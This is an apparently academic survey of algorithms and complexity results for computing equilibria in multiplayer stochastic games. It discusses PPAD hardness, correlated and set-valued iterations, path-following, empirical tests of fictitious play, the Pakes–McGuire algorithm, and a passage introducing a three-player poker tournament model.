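Deng and colleagues consider discounted games with any number of players, given as explicit tables of rewards and transition probabilities. Given such a game and a whole number L written in binary, the task is to find stationary strategies from which no player can gain more than 1/L by deviating, at any starting state. They prove that this problem is PPAD-complete. Hardness follows from the hardness of one-shot games, which are the special case with one state and γ = 0. Their new result is that the problem is still in PPAD with many states and an infinite horizon.

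Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, could not verify one step in an early version of that proof and gave their own. They assume that 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε grow at most polynomially with the size of the game. One of their arguments uses a map much like a round of PI-FP. The map computes the true values of the current strategies, adds to each action's probability any gain the player would get by switching to that action in the stage game, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It leaves the strategies unchanged exactly when they form an equilibrium. As with Takahashi's map, repeating the step is not guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium.

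Later theorems show that the outer loop is hard even when the stage games are trivial. In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state, so solving a stage game just means picking that player's best action. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that, for some constant ε > 0, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard in turn-based games with two players and γ = 1/2. Jin and colleagues independently prove hardness for turn-based games at any fixed γ in [1/2, 1). Their proof uses games with many players, but each player controls a single state and receives rewards in at most four states.

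Both proofs build a game from an arithmetic circuit whose outputs can feed back into its inputs. Finding numbers that satisfy all the gates of such a circuit is PPAD-hard. The probability of a certain action in a state represents a number, and a few extra states enforce each gate. To copy a number, for example, Jin and colleagues add a player who chooses between the original's state and the copy's state, and prefers to visit the one where the first action is played more often. If the copy is too low, this player visits the original's state, which penalises the copy's player and gives that player a reason to raise it.

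The problem is hard because the players must behave the same way on every visit to a state. If their strategies may depend on time, backward induction quickly gives an ε-equilibrium of a discounted turn-based game. The difficulty does not come from a distant future. At γ = 1/2, a reward ten periods away counts for less than a thousandth of its size, and a single player's value iteration is nearly exact after ten rounds.

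The same papers show that settling for a weaker form of equilibrium does not make the problem easier. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a random device recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by choosing to ignore the device before seeing its recommendation. Linear programming finds one quickly in a one-shot game. But in a turn-based game only one player acts at a time, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria then amount to stationary Nash equilibria and are just as hard to find.

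These theorems require that no player can gain from any starting state. Daskalakis and colleagues also treat a weaker requirement, which only limits the gain averaged over a random starting state. They prove hardness when the allowed gain is c/S, where S is the number of states and c is a constant. For a constant allowed gain, they had to assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which states that satisfying most of a circuit's gates is as hard as satisfying all of them. OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in 2026. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the proof but still states its own theorem conditionally. The constant-gain result is also still conditional on the conjecture. The conjecture has several forms, which are equivalent by a theorem recalled in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser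 Models* (2026), a paper on assignment markets, so a proof of any one form would establish the constant-gain result.

Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, sharpen these results by replacing the unspecified constant with an explicit one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and total payoffs are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is PPAD-hard for every ε below about 0.0006. This leaves open whether an error of 1% of the payoff range is easy to reach. Hansen and Nie also prove that finding an exact equilibrium of these two-player games is PPAD-complete, and that an equilibrium with rational probabilities always exists if the numbers defining the game are rational. Some three-player turn-based games have only irrational equilibria. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least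 as hard as comparing sums of square roots, a problem not known to be in NP.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one player controls all the transitions but both players affect the rewards. Correlation can matter in these games, so the shortcut through turn-based games is unavailable. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete with two players, two actions each, a constant ε and any fixed γ from 1/16 up to 1. The problem becomes easy if the controlling player does not affect the rewards, or if a single lottery before the game may pick a complete stationary strategy for each player. No-regret learning can compute such a lottery, but the lottery links the players' actions across states and visits, so it is not a separate recommendation rule for each state.

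The following table summarises the worst cases for a suitably small ε and a fixed discount factor.

| What the algorithm must find | Players move at the same time | One player moves in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, time-dependent strategies | PPAD-hard | Polynomial time |
| Nash equilibrium, stationary strategies | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, time-dependent | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
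| Coarse correlated equilibrium, stationary | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

Therefore, whatever its inner solver, update or selection rule, no version of the algorithm can find stationary ε-equilibria in polynomial time on all games unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. On turn-based games, where each round takes little computation, some games would need a very large number of rounds, if the iteration converged on them at all. The theorems do not rule out an algorithm that always converges, but slowly, and they do not show that typical games or games with special structure are hard. Jin and colleagues show that if each player in a turn-based game receives rewards in only one state, which that player controls, and these rewards all have the same sign, the players can reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time by improving their strategies in turn.

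### Correlated equilibria at each stage

Replacing the Nash equilibrium in each stage game by a correlated equilibrium makes the inner loop easy. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by disobeying even after seeing the recommendation. Let x(a) be the probability that the device recommends the joint action a. For every player i and every pair of actions b and c, the condition is

Σ x(a) [Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

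where the sum runs over the joint actions in which player i is told to use b, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. With Q fixed, these conditions are linear in x, so a linear program can find a solution and even choose the one with the largest total payoff. With four players and ten actions each, the program has 10,000 unknowns and 360 such conditions.

Backward induction then works as it does for Nash equilibria in games of fixed length. With T periods and S states, it solves T × S linear programs. For a discounted game, it can ignore rewards after period T, as with FiniteVI above. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the game's tables, 1/(1 − γ), and log(1/ε), though the tables grow exponentially with the number of players.

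The same linear program cannot find stationary recommendations directly, because the values in Q would depend on the recommendations in every state and the conditions would contain products of unknowns. Iterating until the values settle may not work either, since the values in the two-state game above also cycle with correlated equilibria.

The players also need the device during play. In the technical-standards game, a device can toss a coin to pick the standard for both firms, which gives each firm 1.5 on average. If the firms instead toss separate coins, they agree only half the time and average 0.75 each. Either firm could then average 1 by always choosing its own standard, so tossing separate coins is not an equilibrium.

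In the scheme above, players learn their recommendations one period at a time. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, which is a stricter notion, each player receives a plan for the whole game at the start and must still be willing to follow it. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for computing such an equilibrium when the number of players n is fixed. The algorithm also works backward through stage games, but it requires a correlated equilibrium that meets an extra condition on the expected payoffs. With H periods and at most A actions per player, its running time is S times a power of AH/ε, where the exponent is proportional to n.

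### Iterating on sets of payoffs

Backward induction finds an equilibrium but can miss better ones. If the price-war game has a known last period, both firms undercut in it. Holding in the period before is then worth at most 2.9, less than the 3 from undercutting, so both firms undercut there too, and so on back to the start. Each firm gets 1 however long the game lasts, although both could get 20 in the infinite game. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, use a game of the same form to show that a longer horizon does not fix this.

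As a remedy, Murray and Gordon proposed in 2007 storing a set of payoff vectors for each state instead of one value per player. The set W(s) contains every payoff vector that might still be achievable from state s. One update of W(s) tests candidates as follows.

1. Choose a probability for each joint action that a coordinator could recommend, and for each joint action and next state s′ promise the players a payoff vector from W(s′).
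2. Compute each player's payoff from obeying, which is the expected reward plus γ times the promised payoff.
3. Compute the payoff from disobeying, assuming that the coordinator then switches to the vector in W(s′) that is worst for the player who disobeyed.
4. If no player prefers to disobey, put the vector of payoffs from obeying into the new set.

The update collects the vectors from all choices that pass. It needs no selection rule, because it keeps every equilibrium payoff.

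In the price-war game, suppose for simplicity that the coordinator never randomises. No firm can earn more than 3 per period, so the calm state starts with all pairs of values between 0 and 30. Recommending that both firms undercut always passes and gives (1, 1). Recommending that only one firm undercuts fails, because the other would get 0 by holding and could get 1 by undercutting. Recommending that both hold passes if each firm's promised value w is at least 10/9, so that 2 + 0.9w is at least 3. The first update therefore leaves (1, 1) and all pairs of values between 3 and 29. The second leaves (1, 1) and all pairs between 4.7 and 28.1. After 28 updates, both values in every remaining pair other than (1, 1) are within 1 of 20. The iteration finds both equilibria that do not randomise, while VI-FP finds only one of them, depending on where it starts.

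A coordinator that randomises can achieve more. For example, it can recommend with equal probability either that both firms hold or that only firm 2 undercuts, and promise each firm 20 if both hold. Firm 1 then gets 10 on average and firm 2 gets 11.5. Firm 1 obeys because firm 2 might be holding too. When told to undercut, firm 2 obeys because undercutting gives it 3, while holding would give it only 2.9 if the coordinator then recommended that both firms undercut.

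The update on sets is monotone, though it is not a contraction. A larger set allows more promises and harsher punishments, so updating it never produces a smaller result. If the iteration starts with all conceivable payoffs, each set contains the next, so the iteration cannot cycle, and the sets never lose a payoff that some equilibrium achieves. Gan and Majumdar prove that the sets converge to the largest fixed point, which is exactly the set of achievable payoffs.

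In return, the algorithm has to store and search sets in n dimensions. Gan and Majumdar's method approximates them and finds a correlated equilibrium whose value is within ε of the best one, as long as players may be able to gain up to δ by disobeying. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in

(1/(εδ(1 − γ)))ⁿ⁺¹.

With three players, ε = δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this quantity is 10²⁰, so the bound describes how the running time grows but does not suggest that it is practical. For turn-based games, the dependence on the number of players becomes polynomial. The tolerance δ is necessary because without it, even getting within a constant factor of the best value is NP-hard.

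*Solving Stochastic Games* (Dermed and Isbell, 2009) had already extended Murray and Gordon's method and reported using orders of magnitude less computation than the theoretical prediction. Gan and Majumdar object that the paper lacks proofs for its main claims. All these methods produce strategies with memory, because the coordinator must keep track of its promises and punishments. The guarantee therefore does not conflict with the hardness of computing stationary equilibria.

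### Following a path to an equilibrium

Homotopy methods still target a stationary Nash equilibrium. They start from an easier problem with a known solution and gradually change it into the game, adjusting the solution along the way. Herings and Peeters developed such a method for stochastic games in 2004. At the start, each player solves a Markov decision process against a fixed guess of how the others play. The method then gradually shifts all the weight from the guess to the others' actual strategies. For almost all games, the solutions form a path that ends at a stationary equilibrium.

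Eibelshäuser and Poensgen use a different starting problem, in which players make random mistakes. In each state, players choose each action with probability proportional to exp(λq), where q is the action's expected payoff in the stage game. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and policy evaluation gives the values. As λ grows, mistakes become rarer, and in the limit players use only best responses.

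In the price-war game, the path starts with each firm holding with probability one half, which makes the calm state worth about 1.94. Undercutting is then slightly better than holding. Near λ = 1, the firms hold about 40% of the time, and the path ends with both firms undercutting and the calm state worth 1. The other two equilibria are the ends of a second path, which never reaches λ = 0. A path can also turn back, with λ falling for a while before it rises again. The method has to follow such turns, because raising λ in fixed steps would lose the path.

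As in End of the Line, the guarantee covers where the path leads but not its length. Deng and colleagues note that finding the end of a particular path in that problem is PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder than finding just any endpoint.

Each step also involves the whole game, because the unknowns are the action probabilities and values in all states, and changing one state's value affects the stage games in states that can lead to it. With 1,000 states, three players and five actions each, there are 18,000 unknowns, and each step along the path requires solving a linear system of about that size. VI-FP would instead solve 1,000 separate stage games.

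Path-following has also solved a small multiplayer game on which other general methods failed. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested the methods in the Gambit software package on three-player Kuhn poker, which uses a four-card deck, after removing actions that are never useful. Only the logit method, which is a path-following method, solved the game. It took just over 40 seconds, and no player could gain more than 0.000017 by deviating from its solution. Ganzfried's own method, which gives all the equilibrium conditions to a solver for quadratic programs, took under 2.5 seconds and was accurate to rounding error. The test game was a single poker hand with no continuation values, so it does not show how either method would perform with many states.

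### Stackelberg value iteration

Changing the order of moves also simplifies the stage games. In a Stackelberg game, a leader acts first and a follower responds after seeing the leader's action. Solving a stage game then means finding the follower's best reply to each action and letting the leader choose among the results. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study value iteration with this rule for two players, assuming rewards between −1 and 1 and no ties. They prove that after k rounds the leader's action values differ from their equilibrium levels by at most

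6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε limits how much either player could lose if the other chose a different action, both in equilibrium and in every round, and the user cannot set it. With ε = 0, this is the saddle-point condition that Hu and Wellman needed for Nash-Q. Jeong and Lee show that some ε always satisfies their assumption, but the value they give is 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9. The second term of the bound is then 600, although two action values can never differ by more than 20. At this discount factor, the bound is informative only if ε is below 2/3. In games where one player's choice can hurt the other by more than that, the bound does not exclude cycles.

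## Experiments on random games and on models of industries

The hardness theorems concern worst-case games, and theorists built the counterexamples above to make the iteration fail. To learn how often it fails on other games, researchers have run it on randomly generated stochastic games. They have also tested the stage solvers separately on one-shot games. Economists have used a closely related algorithm since the 1990s to study competing firms.

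### Random stochastic games

Zinkevich and colleagues drew every player's reward for every joint action as a random integer from 0 to 99. Each joint action led deterministically to a randomly drawn next state, and γ was 0.75 in all games. They ran local updates for 1,000 rounds and counted a run as converged if no value changed by more than 0.0001 in the last round. They counted it as a cycle if the values instead repeated to within 0.0001 after at most 100 rounds. The tolerance is strict, since the stopping bound 2γδ/(1 − γ) limits what any player could gain by deviating from a converged result to 0.0006, in games where a player's total payoff can reach 396.

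In the first set of games, two players took turns, with player 1 choosing in odd-numbered states and player 2 in even-numbered ones. The games had two to five states and two to ten actions, with 1,000 games for each combination, or 36,000 in all. For the worst combination, the method failed to converge to a stationary equilibrium in roughly one game in ten.

Of the games on which the iteration failed, 48% had no stationary equilibrium without randomisation, like the two-state game above. The iteration was unlikely to solve these, because in a turn-taking game it picks a single best action in every state unless there is a tie. The other 52% did have a stationary equilibrium without randomisation, but the iteration failed to find one. If a converged run counts as a cycle of length one, 99.99% of runs ended in a cycle, or all but about four of the 36,000.

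In the second set, both players had two or three actions in every state and moved at the same time. On 100 games of each size, Zinkevich and colleagues tried eight rules for solving the stage games. One rule picks the Nash equilibrium with the largest total payoff, and five pick correlated equilibria by criteria such as the largest total or the best result for player 1. The last two do not compute equilibria. The first of these assumes that the other player will cooperate fully, and the second uses security levels.

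Convergence became rarer as the number of states grew. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight rules led to a stationary equilibrium. There were only 100 games of this size, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 35%. The update with security levels is a contraction and always converges, so in the games where every rule failed, it must have converged to strategies that were not an equilibrium. The description of the experiment gives the range as two to nine states, but the plotted results go up to ten, so the description is probably wrong.

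Cycles were again much easier to find. The rule that picks the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff reached a cycle in about 99% of the games.

Zinkevich and colleagues attribute the effect of size to the greater chance that a larger game contains some group of states on which the values cycle. If each state added the same independent risk, a success rate of 74% with ten states would mean 97% per state, and only about 5% of games with 100 states would converge. This extrapolation is crude because the states of a game affect one another, but it shows why little can be inferred about games with thousands of states from results for ten.

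Other features of the design also limit the conclusions that the failure rates support. The rates probably depend on γ, but the experiment used only one value. With γ close to 0, the continuation values hardly matter and the iteration converges almost at once. Deterministic transitions may also make failure more likely. When the next state is partly random, changing an action only shifts some probabilities, so the values should jump less. The experiment also did not measure how much a player could gain by deviating when a run failed to converge, and some of those runs may have passed through strategies that were good enough for practical use.

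All the games had two players. Adding a third player who has no choices turns any of the failures into a three-player failure, so more players do not remove the problem. These results do not show whether the failure rate is higher or lower for random games with three active players. The stage games were small enough to solve almost exactly, and in the turn-taking games solving them only meant comparing a few numbers, so the results show that the outer loop can fail by itself. When three or more players move at once, the inner loop also introduces errors.

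### Fictitious play on one-shot games

In the comparison cited earlier, Ganzfried (2020) measured those errors for fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization in games with different numbers of players and actions. There were 10,000 or 100,000 games of each size, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each cell of the table shows the most that any player could gain by deviating, averaged over the games, first for fictitious play and then for counterfactual regret minimization.

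| Players | 3 actions each | 5 actions each | 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0008 / 0.0009 | 0.0038 / 0.0038 | 0.0124 / 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.0075 / 0.0077 | 0.0224 / 0.0231 | 0.0557 / 0.0596 |
| 4 | 0.0195 / 0.0195 | 0.0464 / 0.0512 | 0.0666 / 0.0832 |
| 5 | 0.0330 / 0.0351 | 0.0545 / 0.0663 | 0.0434 / 0.0635 |

Both methods ran for 10,000 iterations, except on the largest games, where they ran for 1,000. Fictitious play was never significantly worse, and its advantage grew with the size of the game.

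However, neither method did well on the largest games. If five players with ten actions each choose all actions with equal probability, the expected payoff of an action is an average of 10,000 independent random numbers, so all actions are worth almost the same. The calculated average gain from deviating is then about 0.006, compared with 0.043 for fictitious play. With four players and ten actions each, the figures are about 0.02 and 0.067. Fictitious play starts from these equal probabilities, so its iterations took it further from equilibrium in such games. In the smaller games, the iterations brought it closer. With three players and five actions each, they reduced the gain from about 0.09 to 0.022.

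Games with random payoffs can also be easy because they often have an equilibrium in which no player randomises. If each of n players has m actions, a given joint action is such an equilibrium with probability 1/mⁿ. There are mⁿ joint actions, so a game has one such equilibrium on average, and the probability of at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of actions grows. For this reason, Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) did not use fully random games as a test in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*.

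They found the same weakness in GAMUT, a widely used generator of structured test games. In four of the five classes they examined, a simple search through the joint actions usually found an equilibrium. Only random graphical games, in which a player's payoff depends on the actions of neighbours in a network, consistently required more than this search.

This changes how to interpret the good results of fictitious play on structured games, mentioned earlier, because those games also came from GAMUT. Once the averages are close enough to an equilibrium in which every player has a single best action, each player's best response stays at that action and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The two classes with larger errors were random graphical games, with an average gain of 0.016, and games with random payoffs in which the players' interests conflict as much as possible, with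 an average gain of 0.023.

### Several starting points

A simple way to improve fictitious play is to run it from several starting strategies and keep the result with the smallest gain from deviating. Ganzfried (2022), in *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization*, tested this on random games with three or four players. With three players and five actions, five random starts reduced the average gain from 0.0223 to 0.0069. Choosing each new start as far as possible from the earlier ones reduced it to 0.0060. This second method also reduced the gain from 0.056 to 0.015 with three players and ten actions, and from 0.048 to 0.014 with four players and five actions.

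Most of the benefit comes from having more than one start. In the games with three players and five actions, two starts removed 45% of the error and twenty removed about 90%. Starts near the edges of the strategy space, where players use few of their actions, worked better than evenly spaced ones. The computation grows in proportion to the number of starts, but the runs are independent and can use separate processor cores.

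*Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games* (Ganzfried, 2025), the published version of the 2020 comparison, applies the same idea to games on which fictitious play is known to fail. One is a version of Shapley's game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. Of 100,000 random starts, 33,403 led to strategies from which no player could gain as much as 0.0001 by switching. Starting at the equilibrium itself did not work, because all three actions are then equally good and the algorithm has to pick one as the first best response, which moves the averages away from the equilibrium. In an eight-action coordination game by Foster and Young, only 182 of 100,000 starts succeeded. It is still unknown whether there is a game on which fictitious play fails from every start.

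Keeping the best of several runs inside VI-FP can make the values jump from one round to the next. The runs may approach different equilibria, and a small change in the continuation values can alter which run has the smallest error, so the selection switches between equilibria. This problem can't be seen in tests on single games, and using the same starts in every round does not prevent it. A program could instead choose the run closest to the previous round's strategies, provided its error is acceptable.

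### Exact solvers

An exact solver removes the inner loop's error if it finishes in time. Most recent ones use the same description of an equilibrium. For each player i, let vᵢ be the payoff from a best response. The shortfall of an action is vᵢ minus what that action earns against the others' strategies. In an equilibrium no shortfall is negative, and

(probability of the action) × (its shortfall) = 0

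for every action, because players use only actions that are best responses. The shortfalls contain products of the other players' probabilities, which makes these conditions hard to solve.

Černý and colleagues minimise the largest of these products, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If the solver stops early with a largest product of w, no player can gain more than w times the largest number of actions any player has by changing strategy. The search divides the possible strategies and payoffs into boxes. In each box, it replaces the products of unknowns with linear bounds to calculate a lower bound on the objective. It discards the box if this lower bound is above the best value found so far, and otherwise splits it. The method first runs a faster solver, which may find only a local minimum, because starting with a low value lets the search discard many boxes immediately.

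The method found an equilibrium within the one-hour limit on all 96 random graphical games, which had up to six players and six actions each. Two earlier exact methods solved 19 and 20 of them. ADIDAS, an approximate method based on gradient descent, also returned a solution for all 96. When stopped at the accuracy ADIDAS reached, the new method was faster than ADIDAS on the smaller games and about as fast on the largest. The largest games have 46,656 joint actions, and storing the payoffs becomes the main obstacle beyond that size.

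The running time of exact solvers can rise sharply as games get larger. Ganzfried's quadratic programming method, described above, took on average 0.06 seconds on random games with three players and three actions, 0.52 seconds with five actions and 7.0 seconds with six. It took 0.33 seconds with four players and three actions, and 0.19 seconds with five players and two. A stochastic game with 1,000 states that needs 60 rounds requires solving 60,000 stage games. With three players and five actions, this would take nearly nine hours on one machine of the kind used, and with six actions almost five days. Fictitious play with 10,000 iterations needs only a few million arithmetic operations for a stage game of either size.

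Small changes in a program's formulation of the problem can matter as much as the size of the game. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player has 16 situations in which to choose an action, because players see their own card but not the others'. The quadratic programming method failed to solve the full game in 24 hours, but the logit path-following method returned a solution in 2 minutes and 34 seconds.

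In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) then used the payoffs to limit the unknowns. For instance, no shortfall can exceed the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, which is 6 chips. The solver found nothing in 300 seconds without these limits, but finished in 0.6 to 16.3 seconds with each of eight combinations of them. Tighter limits did not always help, and one of the looser sets was the fastest. These times come from single runs on one game, so the ranking may differ for other games.

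### Descent methods and learned solvers

Descent methods treat the players' gains from deviating as an error and reduce it step by step. In *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) minimise the sum of all players' gains, changing all the strategies together. They report more accurate results than fictitious play and regret matching on several types of GAMUT games. Their convergence theorem assumes that each player's expected payoff is a convex function of all the strategies. This is true only if the players' actions do not interact, because an expected payoff multiplies the probabilities of different players' actions. In most games the descent can therefore stop at a local minimum where some player still gains by deviating, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

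Minimising the sum works better than minimising the largest gain directly, even when the largest gain is what matters. In three-player Kuhn poker with a five-card deck, Ganzfried found that the first approach reduced the largest gain to 0.0016 chips and the second only to 0.0236. The sum changes more smoothly, so the effect of a small step better predicts the effect of a larger one. With six cards, fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization both did better than pure descent throughout 20,000 iterations. The combination described earlier, which starts with fictitious play and then switches to descent, avoids the weakness of each. So far, it has succeeded in a single family of poker games.

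Regret-based methods have a more basic problem in games with more than two players. They guarantee that the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, but to get a Nash equilibrium, a program has to use each player's average strategy separately. In the technical-standards game, for example, if both firms choose the first standard in odd iterations and the second in even ones, neither has any regret. But their average strategies are then to choose each standard half the time, independently of each other, which is not an equilibrium.

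Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, train a neural network to adjust a regret-based method so that the players' choices become less correlated. The method keeps its original guarantee, and it came closer to Nash equilibria than earlier regret-based methods on the kinds of games used for training. It also found the closest approximation to a Nash equilibrium that its developers knew of for three-player Leduc poker, a larger game than Kuhn poker. A solver trained this way might suit the stage games of a stochastic game, because they resemble each other from round to round, but this use is untested.

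### The Pakes–McGuire algorithm

Economists do similar computations when they model industries with a few large firms. In the framework of Ericson and Pakes, the state lists the quality or efficiency level of every firm. Firms earn profits that depend on these levels, invest to improve their own, and may enter or leave the market. *Computing Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria* (Pakes and McGuire, 1994) gave the standard algorithm for finding a stationary equilibrium of such a model.

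The algorithm stores a value and an investment for every firm in every state. In a round, each firm takes its rivals' investments from the previous round as given. Suppose that an investment of x succeeds with probability ax/(1 + ax), where a is a constant. Let A be the firm's expected continuation value if its investment succeeds and B the value if it fails, both computed from the old values and the rivals' old investments. The firm chooses x to maximise

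−x + γ [B + (A − B) ax/(1 + ax)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = (√(γa(A − B)) − 1)/a,

or no investment if this is negative or if success brings no benefit. With a = 3, γ = 0.9 and A − B = 2, the firm invests 0.44 and succeeds with probability 0.57. Its new value is the current profit plus the maximised expression.

The Pakes–McGuire algorithm has the same outer loop as VI-FP, but at each state it computes only one best response per firm before updating the values. VI-FP would hold the continuation values fixed and keep adjusting the firms' investments until no firm could gain by changing its own. Each round of the Pakes–McGuire algorithm takes much less computation, but the strategies in an early round generally do not form an equilibrium of any stage game. If the values and investments both stop changing, every firm is responding optimally to its rivals' current strategies,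 and in a discounted game the result is a stationary equilibrium.

Two features of these models help the iteration. The best investment changes continuously with the values, so firms do not switch abruptly between actions as they do in the price-war game. Economists also usually assume that firms with the same level behave alike, so a firm's value depends only on its own level and on how many rivals have each level. With five firms and ten levels, there are 100,000 ordered lists of levels but only 7,150 values to store.

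### Damping

Updating all firms at once can still make the iteration overshoot. If each firm expects its rivals to invest heavily, all may cut their investment. In the next round, each firm sees that its rivals invest little, and all of them raise it again. Damping reduces such swings by moving only part of the way to the new result:

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × updated value,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The program can treat the investments in the same way. Damping does not change the fixed points, because at a fixed point the old and updated values are equal.

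If one round multiplies a small error near an equilibrium by μ, damping changes that factor to 1 − λ + λμ. When μ = −1.5, the undamped errors change sign and grow by half in every round. With λ = 0.5, the factor is −0.25 and the iteration converges quickly. When μ = 0.9, however, the same damping raises the factor to 0.95 and roughly doubles the number of rounds. The stopping test must also be stricter, since damping makes the values change less per round even when they are just as far from the solution.

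Damping works when the update is smooth but overshoots. If the update jumps, as it can in games with finitely many actions, smaller steps shrink the swings around the jump but may not end them.

### Equilibria that the iteration cannot reach

If μ is greater than 1, damping does not help. With μ = 1.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5λ, which is above 1 for every positive λ. The error keeps its sign and grows, so the iteration moves away from the equilibrium even if it starts very close.

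The mixed equilibrium of the price-war game behaves in this way under Pakes–McGuire updates. Suppose the firms start with the correct value of 2.07 but hold with probability 0.55 instead of 0.536. Holding then yields 2.12 and undercutting yields 2.10, so each firm's best response is to hold. With λ = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.595, which makes holding even more attractive, and the iteration ends with both firms always holding. If the probability starts at 0.52, undercutting is better and the iteration ends with both firms undercutting.

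Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, showed that this happens in a realistic industry model. Two firms compete on price. A sale adds to a firm's know-how and lowers its costs, but firms can also forget what they have learned. For some rates of learning and forgetting, the model has several equilibria, up to nine in their computations. They found these equilibria with a homotopy method, which follows a path of equilibria as the forgetting rate δ varies. On some stretches, the path turns back and δ falls. They proved that the Pakes–McGuire algorithm cannot converge to the equilibria on these stretches from nearby starting points.

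The reason lies in what happens at a turn. Let x contain all the values and prices, and let G(x, δ) be the result of one round, so that an equilibrium satisfies x = G(x, δ). Write G′ for the matrix of derivatives of G with respect to x. A small movement along the path satisfies

(I − G′) dx = (∂G/∂δ) dδ.

At a turn, dδ is zero although x is still changing, so I − G′ has no inverse. As the path passes an ordinary turn, the determinant of I − G′ changes sign. This determinant is the product of 1 − μ over all the eigenvalues μ of G′, which are the factors by which errors in different directions grow or shrink. Each pair of complex eigenvalues contributes a positive factor, so if the determinant is negative, at least one real eigenvalue is greater than 1, and errors in its direction grow under any damping.

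An iteration that starts exactly at such an equilibrium would stay there, and some other starting points may also lead to it. But these points have zero volume in the space of possible starts, and rounding errors soon move the iteration away from them, so trying more random starts is not a practical remedy.

Solving each stage game fully does not remove the problem in this model. With fixed continuation values, the pricing game at each state has only one equilibrium, so the multiplicity comes from the firms' expectations about future play. The determinant of I − G′ is the product of two factors, one for the stage games with the values fixed and one for a local update that solves those games exactly. The first factor is positive when each stage game has a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with the values. If the determinant is negative at an equilibrium, the second factor must then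 be negative, so VI-FP with exact stage solutions is also unstable there. Global updates are unstable there too, because they only divide the second factor by the determinant of I − γP^π, which is positive.

When a stage game has several equilibria, the selection rule can affect the result. In the price-war game, a rule that always picks the mixed equilibrium gives each firm a new value of 1 + 2/(0.9V), where V is its current value. Starting from V = 3, the values are 1.74, 2.28, 1.98 and 2.12, and they approach 2.07. Solving the full stage game thus reaches an equilibrium that single best responses cannot, provided the rule picks the right stage-game equilibrium.

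For the same reason, agreement between many runs is weak evidence that a game has only one equilibrium. All the runs may miss the same unstable equilibria. The deviation check confirms only that the computed strategies are an equilibrium, and does not detect others. An economist who wants to know whether a policy change could move an industry to a different equilibrium needs a method that can also find unstable equilibria, such as path-following.

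## A three-player poker tournament

Ganzfried and Sandholm developed VI-FP, PI-FP and FP-MDP to solve the end of a poker tournament, a game with almost a thousand states and a huge number of strategies in each. None of the convergence theorems covers this game, because it has three players with conflicting interests, no discounting and no limit on its length. Ganzfried and Sandholm published a first computation in 2008 and compared the three algorithms in 2009.

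### Chips, prizes and states

In a poker tournament, every player pays an entry fee and receives the same number of chips. Players bet with these chips and drop out when they have none left. Prize money depends only on finishing place. In the 2009 paper's version, ten players pay $10 each, and the last three left receive $50, $30 and $20 for first, second and third place.

A chip therefore has no fixed value in money. Ganzfried and Sandholm give an example in which the last three players have 5,000, 4,900 and 100 chips. The player with 5,000 bets everything, and the player with 4,900 can match the bet for an even chance of winning. If chips were money, matching the bet would gain or lose nothing on average. In the tournament, folding is worth about $40, because the player with 100 chips will probably drop out soon and leave the other two with equal chances of $50 and $30. Matching the bet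 is worth $35, the average of $50 for winning and $20 for losing.

The right decision in a hand therefore depends on the value of each set of stacks that could result. This makes the tournament a stochastic game in which each hand is a stage game and the stacks are the state. Before each hand, two players must make forced bets, a small blind of 300 chips and a big blind of 600. The third player, called the button, makes no forced bet and acts first. The roles rotate after every hand, so a state lists the stacks of the button, the small blind and the big blind in that order. The model has 13,500 chips, counted as 45 units of 300. Dividing 45 units into three stacks means choosing two of the 44 gaps between units, which gives C(44, 2) = 946 non-terminal states.

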